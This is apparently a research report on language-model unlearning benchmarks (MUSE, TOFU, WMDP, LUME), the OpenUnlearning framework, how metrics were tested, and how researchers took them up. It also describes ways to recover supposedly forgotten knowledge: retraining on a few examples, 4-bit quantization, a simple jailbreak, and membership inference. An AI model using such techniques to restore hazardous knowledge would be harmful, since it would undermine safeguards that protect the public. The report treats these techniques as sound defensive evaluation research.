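MUSE came out in July 2024 from a team at the University of Washington, Princeton, Google Research and two other universities. It covers privacy and copyright, not hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks measured too little, so they listed six requirements. The data owner wants the model to stop reciting the text, stop answering questions about it, and show no sign of having been trained on it. The developer wants the model to stay useful, even when the forget set is large and when several removal requests arrive one after another.

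The MUSE benchmark has two collections of text. In the news collection, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles from after August 2023, about five times as much text as in TOFU. In the books collection, the model has to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them. Lee and colleagues chose base models that had not been trained on the articles or the books. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the forget and retain sets together and another on the retain set alone, so MUSE, like TOFU, includes models that were never trained on the forget set.

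The software measures recitation by giving the model the opening of a passage it was meant to forget and scoring how closely its continuation matches the original. It measures knowledge by comparing the model's answers to questions with the correct answers. Both scores use ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap in wording.

The privacy score is more complicated. It relies on a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a text was in a model's training data from how predictable the model finds it. Take one forgotten passage and one passage that the model never saw. AUC is the probability that the forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model. For a model that never trained on either, it should be about 0.5, and for the retrained news model it was 0.47. The score is

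privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / (AUC of the retrained model).

Before unlearning, the AUC was close to zero, because the model assigned higher probabilities to nearly every article it was meant to forget than to the unseen ones, and the leakage was about −100%. Unlearning can also go too far. If the AUC rises to 0.98, the leakage is (0.98 − 0.47)/0.47, or about 109%. The model then assigns lower probabilities to the forgotten articles than to articles it never saw, which makes the forgotten ones just as easy to identify.

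Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. The table shows the news results for several of them, in percent.

| Model | Recites forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Privacy leakage | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
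| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

Gradient ascent came closest to zero leakage, but only because it left the model unable to answer anything. NPO with training on the retain set nearly stopped the model from reciting the articles, yet the model still answered questions about them much better than the retrained model did. A benchmark that measured only recitation or only question answering would not have shown this difference.

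The models' usefulness fell further when Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set to 3.3 million tokens, and again when they processed four requests in a row. Unlearning in successive groups had worked well for Jang, Yoon and colleagues in 2022, but each of their groups had only 6,400 tokens, compared with 800,000 here. Lee and colleagues concluded that existing methods were not ready for real use.

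### One run from start to finish

OpenUnlearning divides an experiment into parts, such as the model, the data, the unlearning method and the metrics. Each part consists of Python code and a short settings file that specifies which code to use and with what values. A tool called Hydra combines the settings files into one experiment. To add a method, a researcher writes the code for its loss, registers it under a name and writes a settings file, without changing the data loading or the tests.

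The instructions in the project's code repository, locuslab's *open-unlearning* (2024), give the following steps for using gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 20 of TOFU's 200 authors.

1. A setup script downloads stored test results for the models the team has published, including those that never learned about the 20 authors.
2. The researcher starts the training program with the settings file for TOFU. This supplies the defaults, including the tests and the location of the starting model, which the team has already fine-tuned on all 200 authors.
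3. The option `forget_split=forget10` selects the 400 questions about the 20 authors as the forget set, and `retain_split=retain90` selects the other 3,600 as the retain set.
4. The option `trainer=GradAscent` selects the method. Changing this one word to `NPO` or `RMU` runs a different method on the same model and data.
5. The program trains the model and saves a checkpoint.
6. A second command tests the checkpoint. The researcher gives it the location of the checkpoint and of the stored results for a model that learned about only the other 180 authors. The program needs those results to compute forget quality, TOFU's measure of how closely the two models' answers match.

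An experiment on this small model takes about 15 minutes and 20 GB of graphics memory, according to Dorna and colleagues. The team also published 16 fine-tuned models, four from each of four base models. In each set, one model was trained on every author and the other three were trained without 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Researchers therefore don't have to train their own comparison models, and different groups can compare their results against the same ones.

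A WMDP run can't include that comparison, because nobody has trained a copy of Zephyr, the model the framework uses for WMDP, without the hazardous text. Instead, the researcher gets multiple-choice scores from the lm-evaluation-harness, a program by the non-profit research group EleutherAI that runs many tests the same way on different models. The harness also includes general tests such as MMLU, so the researcher can check in the same run what else the model has lost.

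### From six methods to thirteen

The OpenUnlearning repository dates from January 2024, when it held the code for TOFU, by Maini and colleagues. By late March 2025, the old web address for that code led to the new framework, which included six unlearning methods but not WMDP. Most of the dates below come from the locuslab update log.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | OpenUnlearning replaces the original TOFU code and supports TOFU and MUSE |
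| 9 March 2025 | RMU |
| 6 April 2025 | Extraction strength, exact memorization and six membership inference attacks; MUSE's privacy score becomes available on TOFU |
| 12 May 2025 | WMDP and the lm-evaluation-harness |
| 19 May 2025 | UNDIAL and AltPO |
| June 2025 | Preprint with 9 methods, 16 metrics and 3 benchmarks |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Published version with 13 methods |

OpenUnlearning added RMU nine weeks before it added WMDP, the benchmark RMU's inventors had designed it for. Until mid-May, users could run RMU in the framework only on news, Harry Potter and material about fictitious authors.

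The version of *OpenUnlearning* in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, still lists three benchmarks and 16 metrics, but the number of methods grew from 9 in June to 13. The repository already listed 11 methods by 22 June, though on a slightly different count.

The team had a stake in some of the work it included. Three of TOFU's five creators are among the framework's authors. Mekala and Dorna also helped invent AltPO, which trains a model to replace a forgotten fact with a plausible false one. They don't seem to have favoured AltPO, since it did poorly in their main ranking.

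### How the team tested the metrics

A metric can miss knowledge that a model still has, or falsely detect knowledge that it lacks. For example, an answer with the right author and sentence form but the wrong book title still overlaps heavily with the correct answer. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics for both faults, in what they call a meta-evaluation. They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more remaining knowledge. They ran all the tests on Llama 3.2 1B, using the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors.

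**Faithfulness.** A faithful metric gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that don't. To test this, the team trained 60 models whose history they knew. Thirty of them, the pool P, had learned about the 20 authors, some from the original questions, some from paraphrases and some from long biographies. The other 30, the pool N, had not. Some of these trained on the other authors alone, some also on false answers to the same questions, and some on biographies of real celebrities. Within each pool, the models also differed in learning rate and length of training. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by picking up on the style of the training text. For a metric m,

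faithfulness = AUC(m(P), m(N)),

which is the probability that a random model from P scores higher than a random model from N. There are 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs. A faithfulness of 0.92 means that the metric puts about 828 of them in the right order, while one that guessed would manage about 450. The team also chose, for each metric, the cut-off score that best separated the two pools.

**Robustness to relearning.** TOFU's retain models supply the baseline that simple relearning tests lack. The team trained unlearned models on the forgotten questions for one pass, and did the same with retain models, which had never seen them. Then

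r = (rise in the retain model's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score), R = min(r, 1).

Suppose both models start at 0.10, and the retain model rises to 0.40 and the unlearned model to 0.60. Then r is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The unlearned model regained the material faster than a model learning it for the first time, so it probably still had some knowledge that the metric had missed. R rates the metric, not the unlearning method.

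**Robustness to quantization.** Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, here four, to save memory. It teaches the model nothing. But unlearning with a low learning rate moves the weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change, so that forgotten answers return. The score is

q = (score before quantization) / (score after quantization), Q = min(q, 1).

If a metric's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, Q is 0.5, which penalizes the metric for missing knowledge that rounding alone could expose. The preprint's formula seems to have the "before" and "after" labels swapped, since as written it would give this metric the maximum score. Swapping the labels doesn't change the result of the relearning formula.

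For these two tests the team used about 400 models produced with eight unlearning methods. They left out any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility, since nobody would use it. They also left out models that still scored above the metric's cut-off, because they wanted to know how far to trust a metric when it indicates that unlearning worked. They dropped a third test, which read the model's knowledge from one of its middle layers, because nearly every metric got a perfect score on it.

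The overall grade is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q. A metric needs both qualities, since one that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly robust but uninformative.

### Extraction strength came first

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
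| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE after a simple jailbreak | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
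| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest exactly. For an answer of |y| tokens,

extraction strength = 1 − k/|y|,

where k is the smallest number of opening tokens that is enough. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. If it needs 18, the figure is 0.1. Exact memorization, which came second, gives the model the correct text so far and counts how often its top guess for the next token is right.

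Extraction strength probably does well because it gives the model the opening words of the right answer. A model that has learned to start its answer differently will fail an ordinary question, but it may still finish the right answer from those words. An earlier comparison of four metrics, which Dorna and colleagues cite, had also favoured extraction strength.

Some weaknesses don't show in the ranking. The truth ratio, TOFU's comparison of right and wrong answers, separated the two pools best but did badly on relearning, where its R of 0.43 means that unlearned models regained the score 2.3 times as fast as retain models. Membership inference also separated the pools well, but quantization easily reversed its results, which casts doubt on privacy scores like MUSE's. Even extraction strength has an R of only 0.68, so it also misses some suppressed knowledge. In their NeurIPS slides, Dorna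 and colleagues concluded that no metric was truly faithful or robust and described their stress tests as incomplete.

The 12 metrics do not include forget quality, TOFU's headline score. Cho, Hwang and colleagues argue in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth* that this score depends heavily on which reference answers the tester uses, and they propose comparing the unlearned model's overall behaviour with the retain model's. The meta-evaluation also leaves out multiple-choice accuracy, the only thing WMDP measures.

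### SimNPO came first, or sixth

Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods on the same model and task, allowing 27 tuning runs for each. They ranked the methods by combining three scores, following the procedure of a 2025 unlearning competition at SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing.

The forgetting score is the harmonic mean of four metrics from the meta-evaluation, each inverted so that a higher value means less knowledge. The privacy score is higher when a model more closely resembles the retain model under four membership inference attacks. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check that answers about the forgotten authors are fluent. The final columns give the harmonic mean of all three scores and the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone.

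| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
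| "I don't know", DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first when privacy is included, just ahead of RMU, but drops to sixth without it. Gradient difference ranks last with privacy included and first without it. Its privacy score is close to zero because it forgets far more than the retain model does, which could easily show an attacker that the model's knowledge of those authors had been altered.

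When the overall score leaves out privacy, six of the eight methods beat the retain model, the ideal that every method is supposed to imitate. The retain model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because even a model that was never trained on facts about an author can guess some of the words in an answer. Its overall score by the two-part formula is about 0.47 (the preprint prints 0.58, which matches the three-part formula). The resulting ranking measures how thoroughly a model avoids the right answer rather than how close it comes to perfect unlearning.

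Neither ranking measures whether that avoidance withstands attack. The team used relearning and quantization to evaluate the metrics but not to score the methods, so the scores don't directly penalize a method that only suppresses knowledge.

Tuning also affected the ranking. Computing the privacy scores requires a retain model, which a developer in practice wouldn't have, so the team chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, then included privacy when ranking the results. A method such as NPO might have scored better on privacy with settings that made it forget less. The NeurIPS slides describe the ranking as highly variable and heavily dependent on tuning. SimNPO's first place is therefore weak evidence that it is the best method, even on TOFU.

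### How little of this concerned WMDP

OpenUnlearning supports WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts, but the project did much less with them than with the other two benchmarks. The table combines what locuslab's repository included on 22 June 2025 with the experiments in the preprint.

| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported since | February 2025 | February 2025 | May 2025 |
| Ready-made script for running the standard methods | Yes | Yes | No |
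| Reference results on the project's leaderboard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison model that never learned the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranking of methods in the preprint | Yes | No | No |
| Meta-evaluation of metrics in the preprint | Yes | No | No |

The gap exists because both the faithfulness test and the relearning test require models known never to have learned the material, and for hazardous biology that would mean pretraining new ones.

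The TOFU results may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. Gradient difference kept a utility of 0.79 on TOFU, but it severely damaged the fluency of a larger Llama model when Che, Casper and colleagues used it to unlearn WMDP's biology text. RMU reduced utility much more than most other methods did on TOFU, yet it was one of the less damaging methods on WMDP. Extraction strength may not transfer either, because it requires an exact text for the model to complete. TOFU's models were trained several times on the same few sentences about each author, whereas a model that learned virology from thousands of differently worded papers may be able to answer questions about a fact without being able to reproduce any particular sentence about it.

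Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need testing on more tasks and methods, and they repeat other researchers' criticism that the popular benchmarks are weak measures of progress. The framework did reduce some of the disorder it was meant to fix, since anyone can now run RMU and NPO on WMDP with the same code. But unlike researchers working on TOFU, those who use WMDP have no stored comparison model and no evidence about how far to trust the score.

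### The same design for models that read images

In October 2026, a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences extended the approach to models that take images as well as text. The framework in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses interchangeable parts and settings files, and the team credits OpenUnlearning with inspiring its tests of metrics. The framework has 12 unlearning methods, of which seven are general, such as NPO and RMU, and five are designed for image-reading models. It supports five benchmarks and eight models from four families.

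Unlike OpenUnlearning, it includes robustness in its ranking of methods. The team attacked each unlearned model with further training, quantization, jailbreaks, reworded images and other techniques, then averaged the resulting robustness score with scores for forgetting and utility. They compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark, with 10% of the data marked for forgetting.

| Model | Overall | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness |
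|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 |
| Never learned the data | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 |
| Gradient difference | 0.647 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.647 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 |
| UNDIAL | 0.640 | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 |
| RMU | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 |
| NPO | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.574 | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 |

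Gradient difference tied for first place with MIP-Editor, which edits the parts of the network most involved in the target knowledge. However, the models' overall scores are close. The top two methods score only 0.025 above a model without unlearning, and three of the ten methods score below it.

The scores also depend on the choice of average. Chen and colleagues use the ordinary mean, which lets a high score make up for a low one. Gradient ascent gets 0.574 this way despite a utility of 0.066, but it would get about 0.17 with the harmonic mean that OpenUnlearning uses. Its robustness may be high partly because the model can't answer much of anything.

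In their test of 13 metrics on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5, BLEU, an older measure of overlap in wording, came first with 0.950. ROUGE-L came second with 0.921, although ROUGE had finished in the lower half of OpenUnlearning's table. Min-K++ came last in both studies. The test did not include extraction strength, so it did not recheck that metric's first place in OpenUnlearning. Their framework includes a safety benchmark, SafeEraser, which covers harmful questions about images, but the team used the privacy data both to rank methods and to test metrics.

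## Whether shared code drove uptake among researchers

Several groups were already using TOFU, WMDP, NPO and RMU in 2024, before the OpenUnlearning framework came out in February 2025, so shared code did not start the spread of unlearning methods. The framework seems to have made it easier to compare many methods on TOFU, and some papers from 2026 depend on it heavily. Any effect on work on hazardous knowledge is much harder to find, because researchers who use WMDP mostly seem to run it with other code.

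### Stars, forks and downloads

GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it and "fork" it to make a copy they can change. The table gives the star and fork counts for the two main repositories, with the date of each count.

| Code | Date of count | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP and RMU | 29 October 2024 | 78 | 21 |
| WMDP and RMU | About August 2025 | 121 | 32 |
| OpenUnlearning | Spring 2025 | 217 | 49 |
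| OpenUnlearning | 22 June 2025 | 295 | 65 |
| OpenUnlearning | NeurIPS, December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 100 |
| OpenUnlearning | January 2026 | 458 | – |

The December figures are Dorna and colleagues' own. The spring count comes from Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects.

OpenUnlearning probably inherited many of its stars from TOFU. Its repository dates from 10 January 2024, the day before Maini and colleagues submitted the TOFU paper, and GitHub keeps a project's stars when its owners rename it. If the framework had started from zero on 27 February 2025, it would have had to gain almost 90 stars a month to reach 217 by 12 May, when it added WMDP. Between June 2025 and January 2026 it gained about 23 a month. This difference isn't proof, because new software often gets a burst of attention at launch, but it makes the first 217 stars weak evidence of demand for a shared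 framework.

OpenUnlearning gained 78 stars between the spring and June counts. Over roughly the same weeks, according to Ecosyste.ms, a reading list of papers on unlearning in language models gained 41 and an older list on machine unlearning in general gained 19. Rising interest in the subject would have raised all three counts, but OpenUnlearning gained the most, so it was probably attracting some users of its own.

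Outside contributions are stronger evidence, because a contributor has to write code that works inside the framework. Dorna and colleagues reported at least five contributed methods by the time of NeurIPS, when the framework had 13 in all. The project was still active in January 2026, when locuslab had changed the code within the previous two weeks and users had opened four issues (bug reports or questions) in the previous month.

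Li and colleagues maintained WMDP's code much less. They made no changes to it between 27 April 2024 and at least late October. By about August 2025, they had updated the instructions to link to the biology forget text on Hugging Face instead of a request form. The repository still went from 78 stars to 121 in the ten months from late October 2024.

Hu and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger all tested RMU in 2024. The OpenUnlearning framework added it only in March 2025, a year after Li and colleagues first submitted the WMDP paper. RMU did have some help from common tools, since its inventors tested it with the lm-evaluation-harness, which many other researchers already used. Its early spread therefore shows that a method could spread without a shared unlearning framework, but does not show that it could have spread without any shared code.

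Counts from Hugging Face are harder to interpret, because a checkpoint can be important to a few influential experiments and still attract little visible attention. In April 2025, the page for *Zephyr_RMU*, the Center for AI Safety's public RMU checkpoint, had three likes and no discussions, although Łucki and colleagues had already built their attacks on that checkpoint and Deeb and Roger had tested it.

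Download figures don't show how many researchers used a file, because one research group can download it many times. A June 2026 listing gives 95,156 downloads for Maini and colleagues' TOFU dataset but does not state the period. The page for OPTML Group's *Reva*, a version of Zephyr trained on WMDP's biology text, shows a figure of 786, apparently its downloads in one month. The two numbers can't be compared without knowing what period the TOFU figure covers.

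Counting citations would overstate how widely researchers used the shared code. For example, *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenUnlearning as one of the efforts to standardise the field, but doesn't mention it when describing its own experimental setup.

### Twelve papers from 2026

The experiments researchers ran are better evidence than any of these counts. A search for recent papers on unlearning in language models, with no benchmark or codebase named in the query, found seven from October and November 2026. Two examine whether unlearning worked. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether a model keeps its associations with a person or thing after it stops answering direct questions about it, and *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) looks for suppressed knowledge in a model's activations. The other five mainly propose new methods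 or training procedures: *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) and *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026).

A targeted search for work on hazardous knowledge found five more papers: the paper by Li, Li and colleagues; *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*; *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026); *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026); and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The last is about a different danger, in which someone uses legitimate deletion requests to damage a model's knowledge of something else.

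| Paper | Benchmark | Unlearning code |
|---|---|---|
| **General search** | | |
| *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* | TOFU, MUSE | OpenUnlearning throughout |
| *ShadowBench* | Its own | No framework confirmed |
| *The Geometry of Ignorance* | Its own set of concepts | Follows OpenUnlearning for one method |
| *Forget What Comes Next* | TOFU, MUSE, WMDP, bioS | Its own public code |
| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | TOFU | No framework confirmed |
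| *Spectral Unlearning* | Forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%, as in TOFU | No framework confirmed |
| *Not All Change Is Damage* | TOFU, FaithUn | Follows the original code for TOFU, FaithUn and RMU |
| **Search for hazards** | | |
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | WMDP biology | No framework confirmed |
| *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* | MUSE, WMDP | No framework confirmed |
| Xiao and colleagues | WMDP without duplicates, dates of events | No framework confirmed |
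| Li, Li and colleagues | WMDP | No framework confirmed |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues | Its own set of entities | No framework confirmed |

Some papers marked "no framework confirmed" may still have used one, since researchers sometimes build on a framework and acknowledge it only in their code.

Of the seven papers from the general search, four used TOFU and a fifth used forget sets of the same sizes as TOFU's. Two relied on OpenUnlearning at least in part, and one used WMDP. Seven papers are too few to estimate shares. Even if they were a random sample of the field, two out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

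Five of the twelve papers used WMDP questions, but none is known to have run them through OpenUnlearning, although the framework had supported WMDP since May 2025.

### How researchers use the framework

A further search for "OpenUnlearning" and "TOFU" favoured papers that use the framework, so the results show what people use it for but not how common it is.

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) tests one new method on both TOFU and WMDP. For TOFU, it uses the OpenUnlearning pipeline, including the framework's rule for choosing which checkpoint to report, and its baselines include all eight methods that Dorna and colleagues ranked, plus two others. For WMDP, it follows the setup of a different paper, and its baselines are RMU, the three older methods that Li and colleagues had compared with CUT in March 2024, and one newer method. In this paper at least, each benchmark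 had its own customary set of baselines, and the WMDP set had hardly changed in two years.

The framework may therefore influence which methods people compare against. AltPO is a possible example. According to Ecosyste.ms, its inventors' repository had one star around the start of 2025. OpenUnlearning added the method in May of that year, and a year later *Retain-Neutral Surrogates* included it as a baseline. Researchers might have run AltPO anyway, but they would have been less likely to adapt all eight methods by hand.

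*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* used OpenUnlearning to compare eleven existing methods, most of them with the same basic training settings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reused the framework as its developers intended, starting from the TOFU models they had released and adding a test with paraphrased questions and another unlearning method. Researchers don't always use everything the framework provides, however. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) ran six methods in OpenUnlearning but describes fine-tuning its own starting model on TOFU, although the developers had already published one made from the same base model.

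### Amazon's benchmark and the competition built on it

More outside groups entered a competition than contributed to OpenUnlearning. In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues describe the benchmark that Amazon staff and researchers at four universities created for that competition, a shared task at SemEval. They thought TOFU and MUSE covered too little, and in particular that neither tested for personal details such as addresses and phone numbers.

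LUME has 1,387 short documents, about half of which the model has to forget. They belong to three tasks:

- 393 invented stories of 150 to 200 words, which stand in for copyrighted fiction.
- 405 biographies of invented people, with fake phone numbers, addresses and US Social Security numbers.
- 589 biographies of real people from Wikipedia.

The stories are invented because the content of a real novel also appears elsewhere. For example, MUSE tests whether a model can forget the Harry Potter books, but Wikipedia and social media contain much of the same information. The real biographies come from the public training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ramakrishna and colleagues fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on all three sets of documents and released the resulting models as common starting points.

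The evaluation covered recitation, factual questions, membership inference and general ability on MMLU. On the larger model, gradient ascent, gradient difference and gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions all drove recitation and question-answering scores to zero at some point during training, which suggests serious damage to the model. The model trained with gradient difference later regained some performance on the retained documents. NPO did less damage, but after ten passes through the data, membership inference could still identify the biographies the model was supposed to have forgotten.

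*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports that the competition attracted over 100 submissions from more than 30 institutions. Some teams probably entered for the ranking and the accompanying publication, so the turnout doesn't show that they adopted a method for later research. But it does suggest that a common task, released models and a deadline can bring in many groups without a general framework. The competition also influenced later evaluation, since Dorna and colleagues took their procedure for combining scores from it. However, none of the twelve papers in the table is known to have used the benchmark itself.

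LUME has no task on hazardous knowledge. It also isn't evidence that Amazon applied unlearning to its own models, because the experiments used OLMo.

### Which explanation fits best

The best-supported explanation is that researchers had a ready benchmark. Other groups took up TOFU within months of its release, and by June 2026 *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) was calling it a standard testbed. That paper uses TOFU because its invented authors allow controlled experiments. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied TOFU's questions and scores to models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right, although the benchmark was not designed for such models.

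Released checkpoints also helped. Nearly three years after TOFU came out, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used the Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 models released with it. But TOFU's checkpoints are not essential, because researchers can make a new starting model with a short fine-tuning run. Checkpoints mattered more for RMU, because anyone could download the finished model and attack it while the biology text was still available only on request.

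Small groups could do all this because the experiments needed little computing power. *Not All Change Is Damage* ran every experiment on one consumer graphics card, a GeForce RTX 5090. *The Geometry of Ignorance* estimates 10 to 20 minutes for each of 63 combinations of model, method and concept, including the attacks, or roughly 10 to 21 hours in total on two larger cards. Researchers can also save time by using a smaller forget set or a smaller model. In *Spectral Unlearning*, ordinary gradient difference took about a sixteenth as long with a 1% forget set as with a 10% one, and a quarter as long on a model with 1 billion parameters as on one with 3 billion.

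Low compute requirements cannot explain why researchers would choose TOFU over WMDP, since unlearning WMDP's text from a 7-billion-parameter model also takes little compute. Only producing a comparison model like TOFU's for hazardous knowledge would take a lot.

General interest in the subject was also growing. By about mid-2025, SourcePulse's page for the *awesome-llm-unlearning* reading list showed 445 stars, and the list covered 184 papers but only one framework. A field with that many papers would probably have produced more users of TOFU and RMU even if no one had maintained shared code.

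Maintained code probably followed popularity as much as it caused it. OpenUnlearning grew out of the TOFU benchmark, and its team included TOFU's creators, who already had an audience. The team added methods that people already wanted to run. A count of papers that use OpenUnlearning with TOFU therefore can't separate the framework's effect from the benchmark's.

OpenUnlearning appeared in February 2025, so it can't have caused the early uptake of any of the four methods and benchmarks. It may have increased uptake afterwards, but the timing doesn't show how many of the later papers would have used the same methods without it. A fairer test would compare methods of similar age and quality, some included in the framework and some not, by counting how often other groups later ran each one. Nobody seems to have done this.

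The addition of WMDP to OpenUnlearning is a rough test of whether convenient code is enough to drive uptake. If it were, hazard researchers should have adopted the framework, but the papers from 2026 show no clear sign that they did. These researchers already had working setups from earlier papers, and the framework offered them less than it offered TOFU users. Maintained code seems most useful where it comes with the data, models and scores that researchers need.

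### Whether easy benchmarks drew work away from hazards

TOFU and LUME both made it easier to publish on invented people than on dangerous knowledge, and some of the 2026 papers fit the idea that this influenced what researchers studied. Only one of the seven papers from the general search used WMDP, and it also tested on TOFU. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* covers WMDP's hazardous subjects in an appendix, but its main results use the harmless subjects of physics, law and economics from the same project.

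However, many of these researchers may never have intended to work on hazards. Invented biographies are a sensible substitute for personal records, and LUME was designed for copyright and privacy, not weapons. Showing that TOFU diverted people from hazards would require evidence that they would otherwise have worked on them, which a count of benchmarks doesn't provide.

WMDP is also easy to run, because its questions are multiple choice and an existing harness can score them. The obstacles were mainly in the unlearning itself, where access to the biology text was restricted for more than a year. There was a good reason for the restriction, but TOFU users faced no similar obstacle.

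Hazard research continued and developed its own common practices. Xiao and colleagues used the version of WMDP that Deeb and Roger had cleaned of overlapping questions, as well as their test, which retrains a model on some facts and checks others. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* used Zephyr, WMDP's biology text and Wikitext, much as Li and colleagues had in 2024. In both cases, researchers reused data and procedures from earlier hazard papers, with no sign that they needed a general framework to do so.

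The clearer problem with the easy benchmarks is that researchers may draw the wrong conclusions from them. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026), Chew, Lu and colleagues criticised benchmarks for models that read images because these benchmarks rely on invented facts taught by fine-tuning, not on knowledge from pretraining. They retested existing methods on a new benchmark of real knowledge, and the results challenged some earlier conclusions. They also changed other parts of the evaluation, such as giving each method its own training settings, so the choice of facts may not explain all of the difference. Researchers who test methods only on TOFU could likewise misjudge how well those methods work on hazardous knowledge.

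## Methods built to resist retraining, and the audits of November 2026

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's lost score by retraining it on ten examples. Several groups have since designed unlearning methods to withstand such retraining. In tests on WMDP, the best of them keeps most of the lost answers from returning and barely lowers measured general ability. But these tests covered at most a few hundred facts, which the researchers had listed individually. Two studies that Anthropic and Microsoft publicised in November 2026 found that older and more widely used methods often leave the knowledge recoverable.

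### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) makes retraining part of the developer's own procedure. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, describe methods of this kind as simulating how an attacker could relearn the unwanted knowledge, so as to prepare against it. The software copies the model, trains the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much the copy has relearned. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. If A(θ) stands for the weights θ after the simulated attack, the developer minimises, in simplified form,

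L_forget(A(θ)) + λ × L_retain(θ),

where L_forget is small when the model does badly on hazardous text and λ sets how strongly to protect everything else. Ordinary methods measure L_forget at θ itself, so a model that merely hides the knowledge can get a perfect result.

The simulation requires a lot of compute, since rehearsing a 50-step attack adds about 50 training steps to a single update. It also prepares the model only for attacks similar to the rehearsed ones.

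TAR was the only method to withstand tampering in the comparison by Che, Casper and colleagues. The model trained with it scored just 36% on WMDP biology after the most effective attack. But that model had lost ten points on MMLU and most of its fluency, so the result is weak evidence that training against simulated attacks would protect a usable model.

### Looking for weights that small changes disturb less

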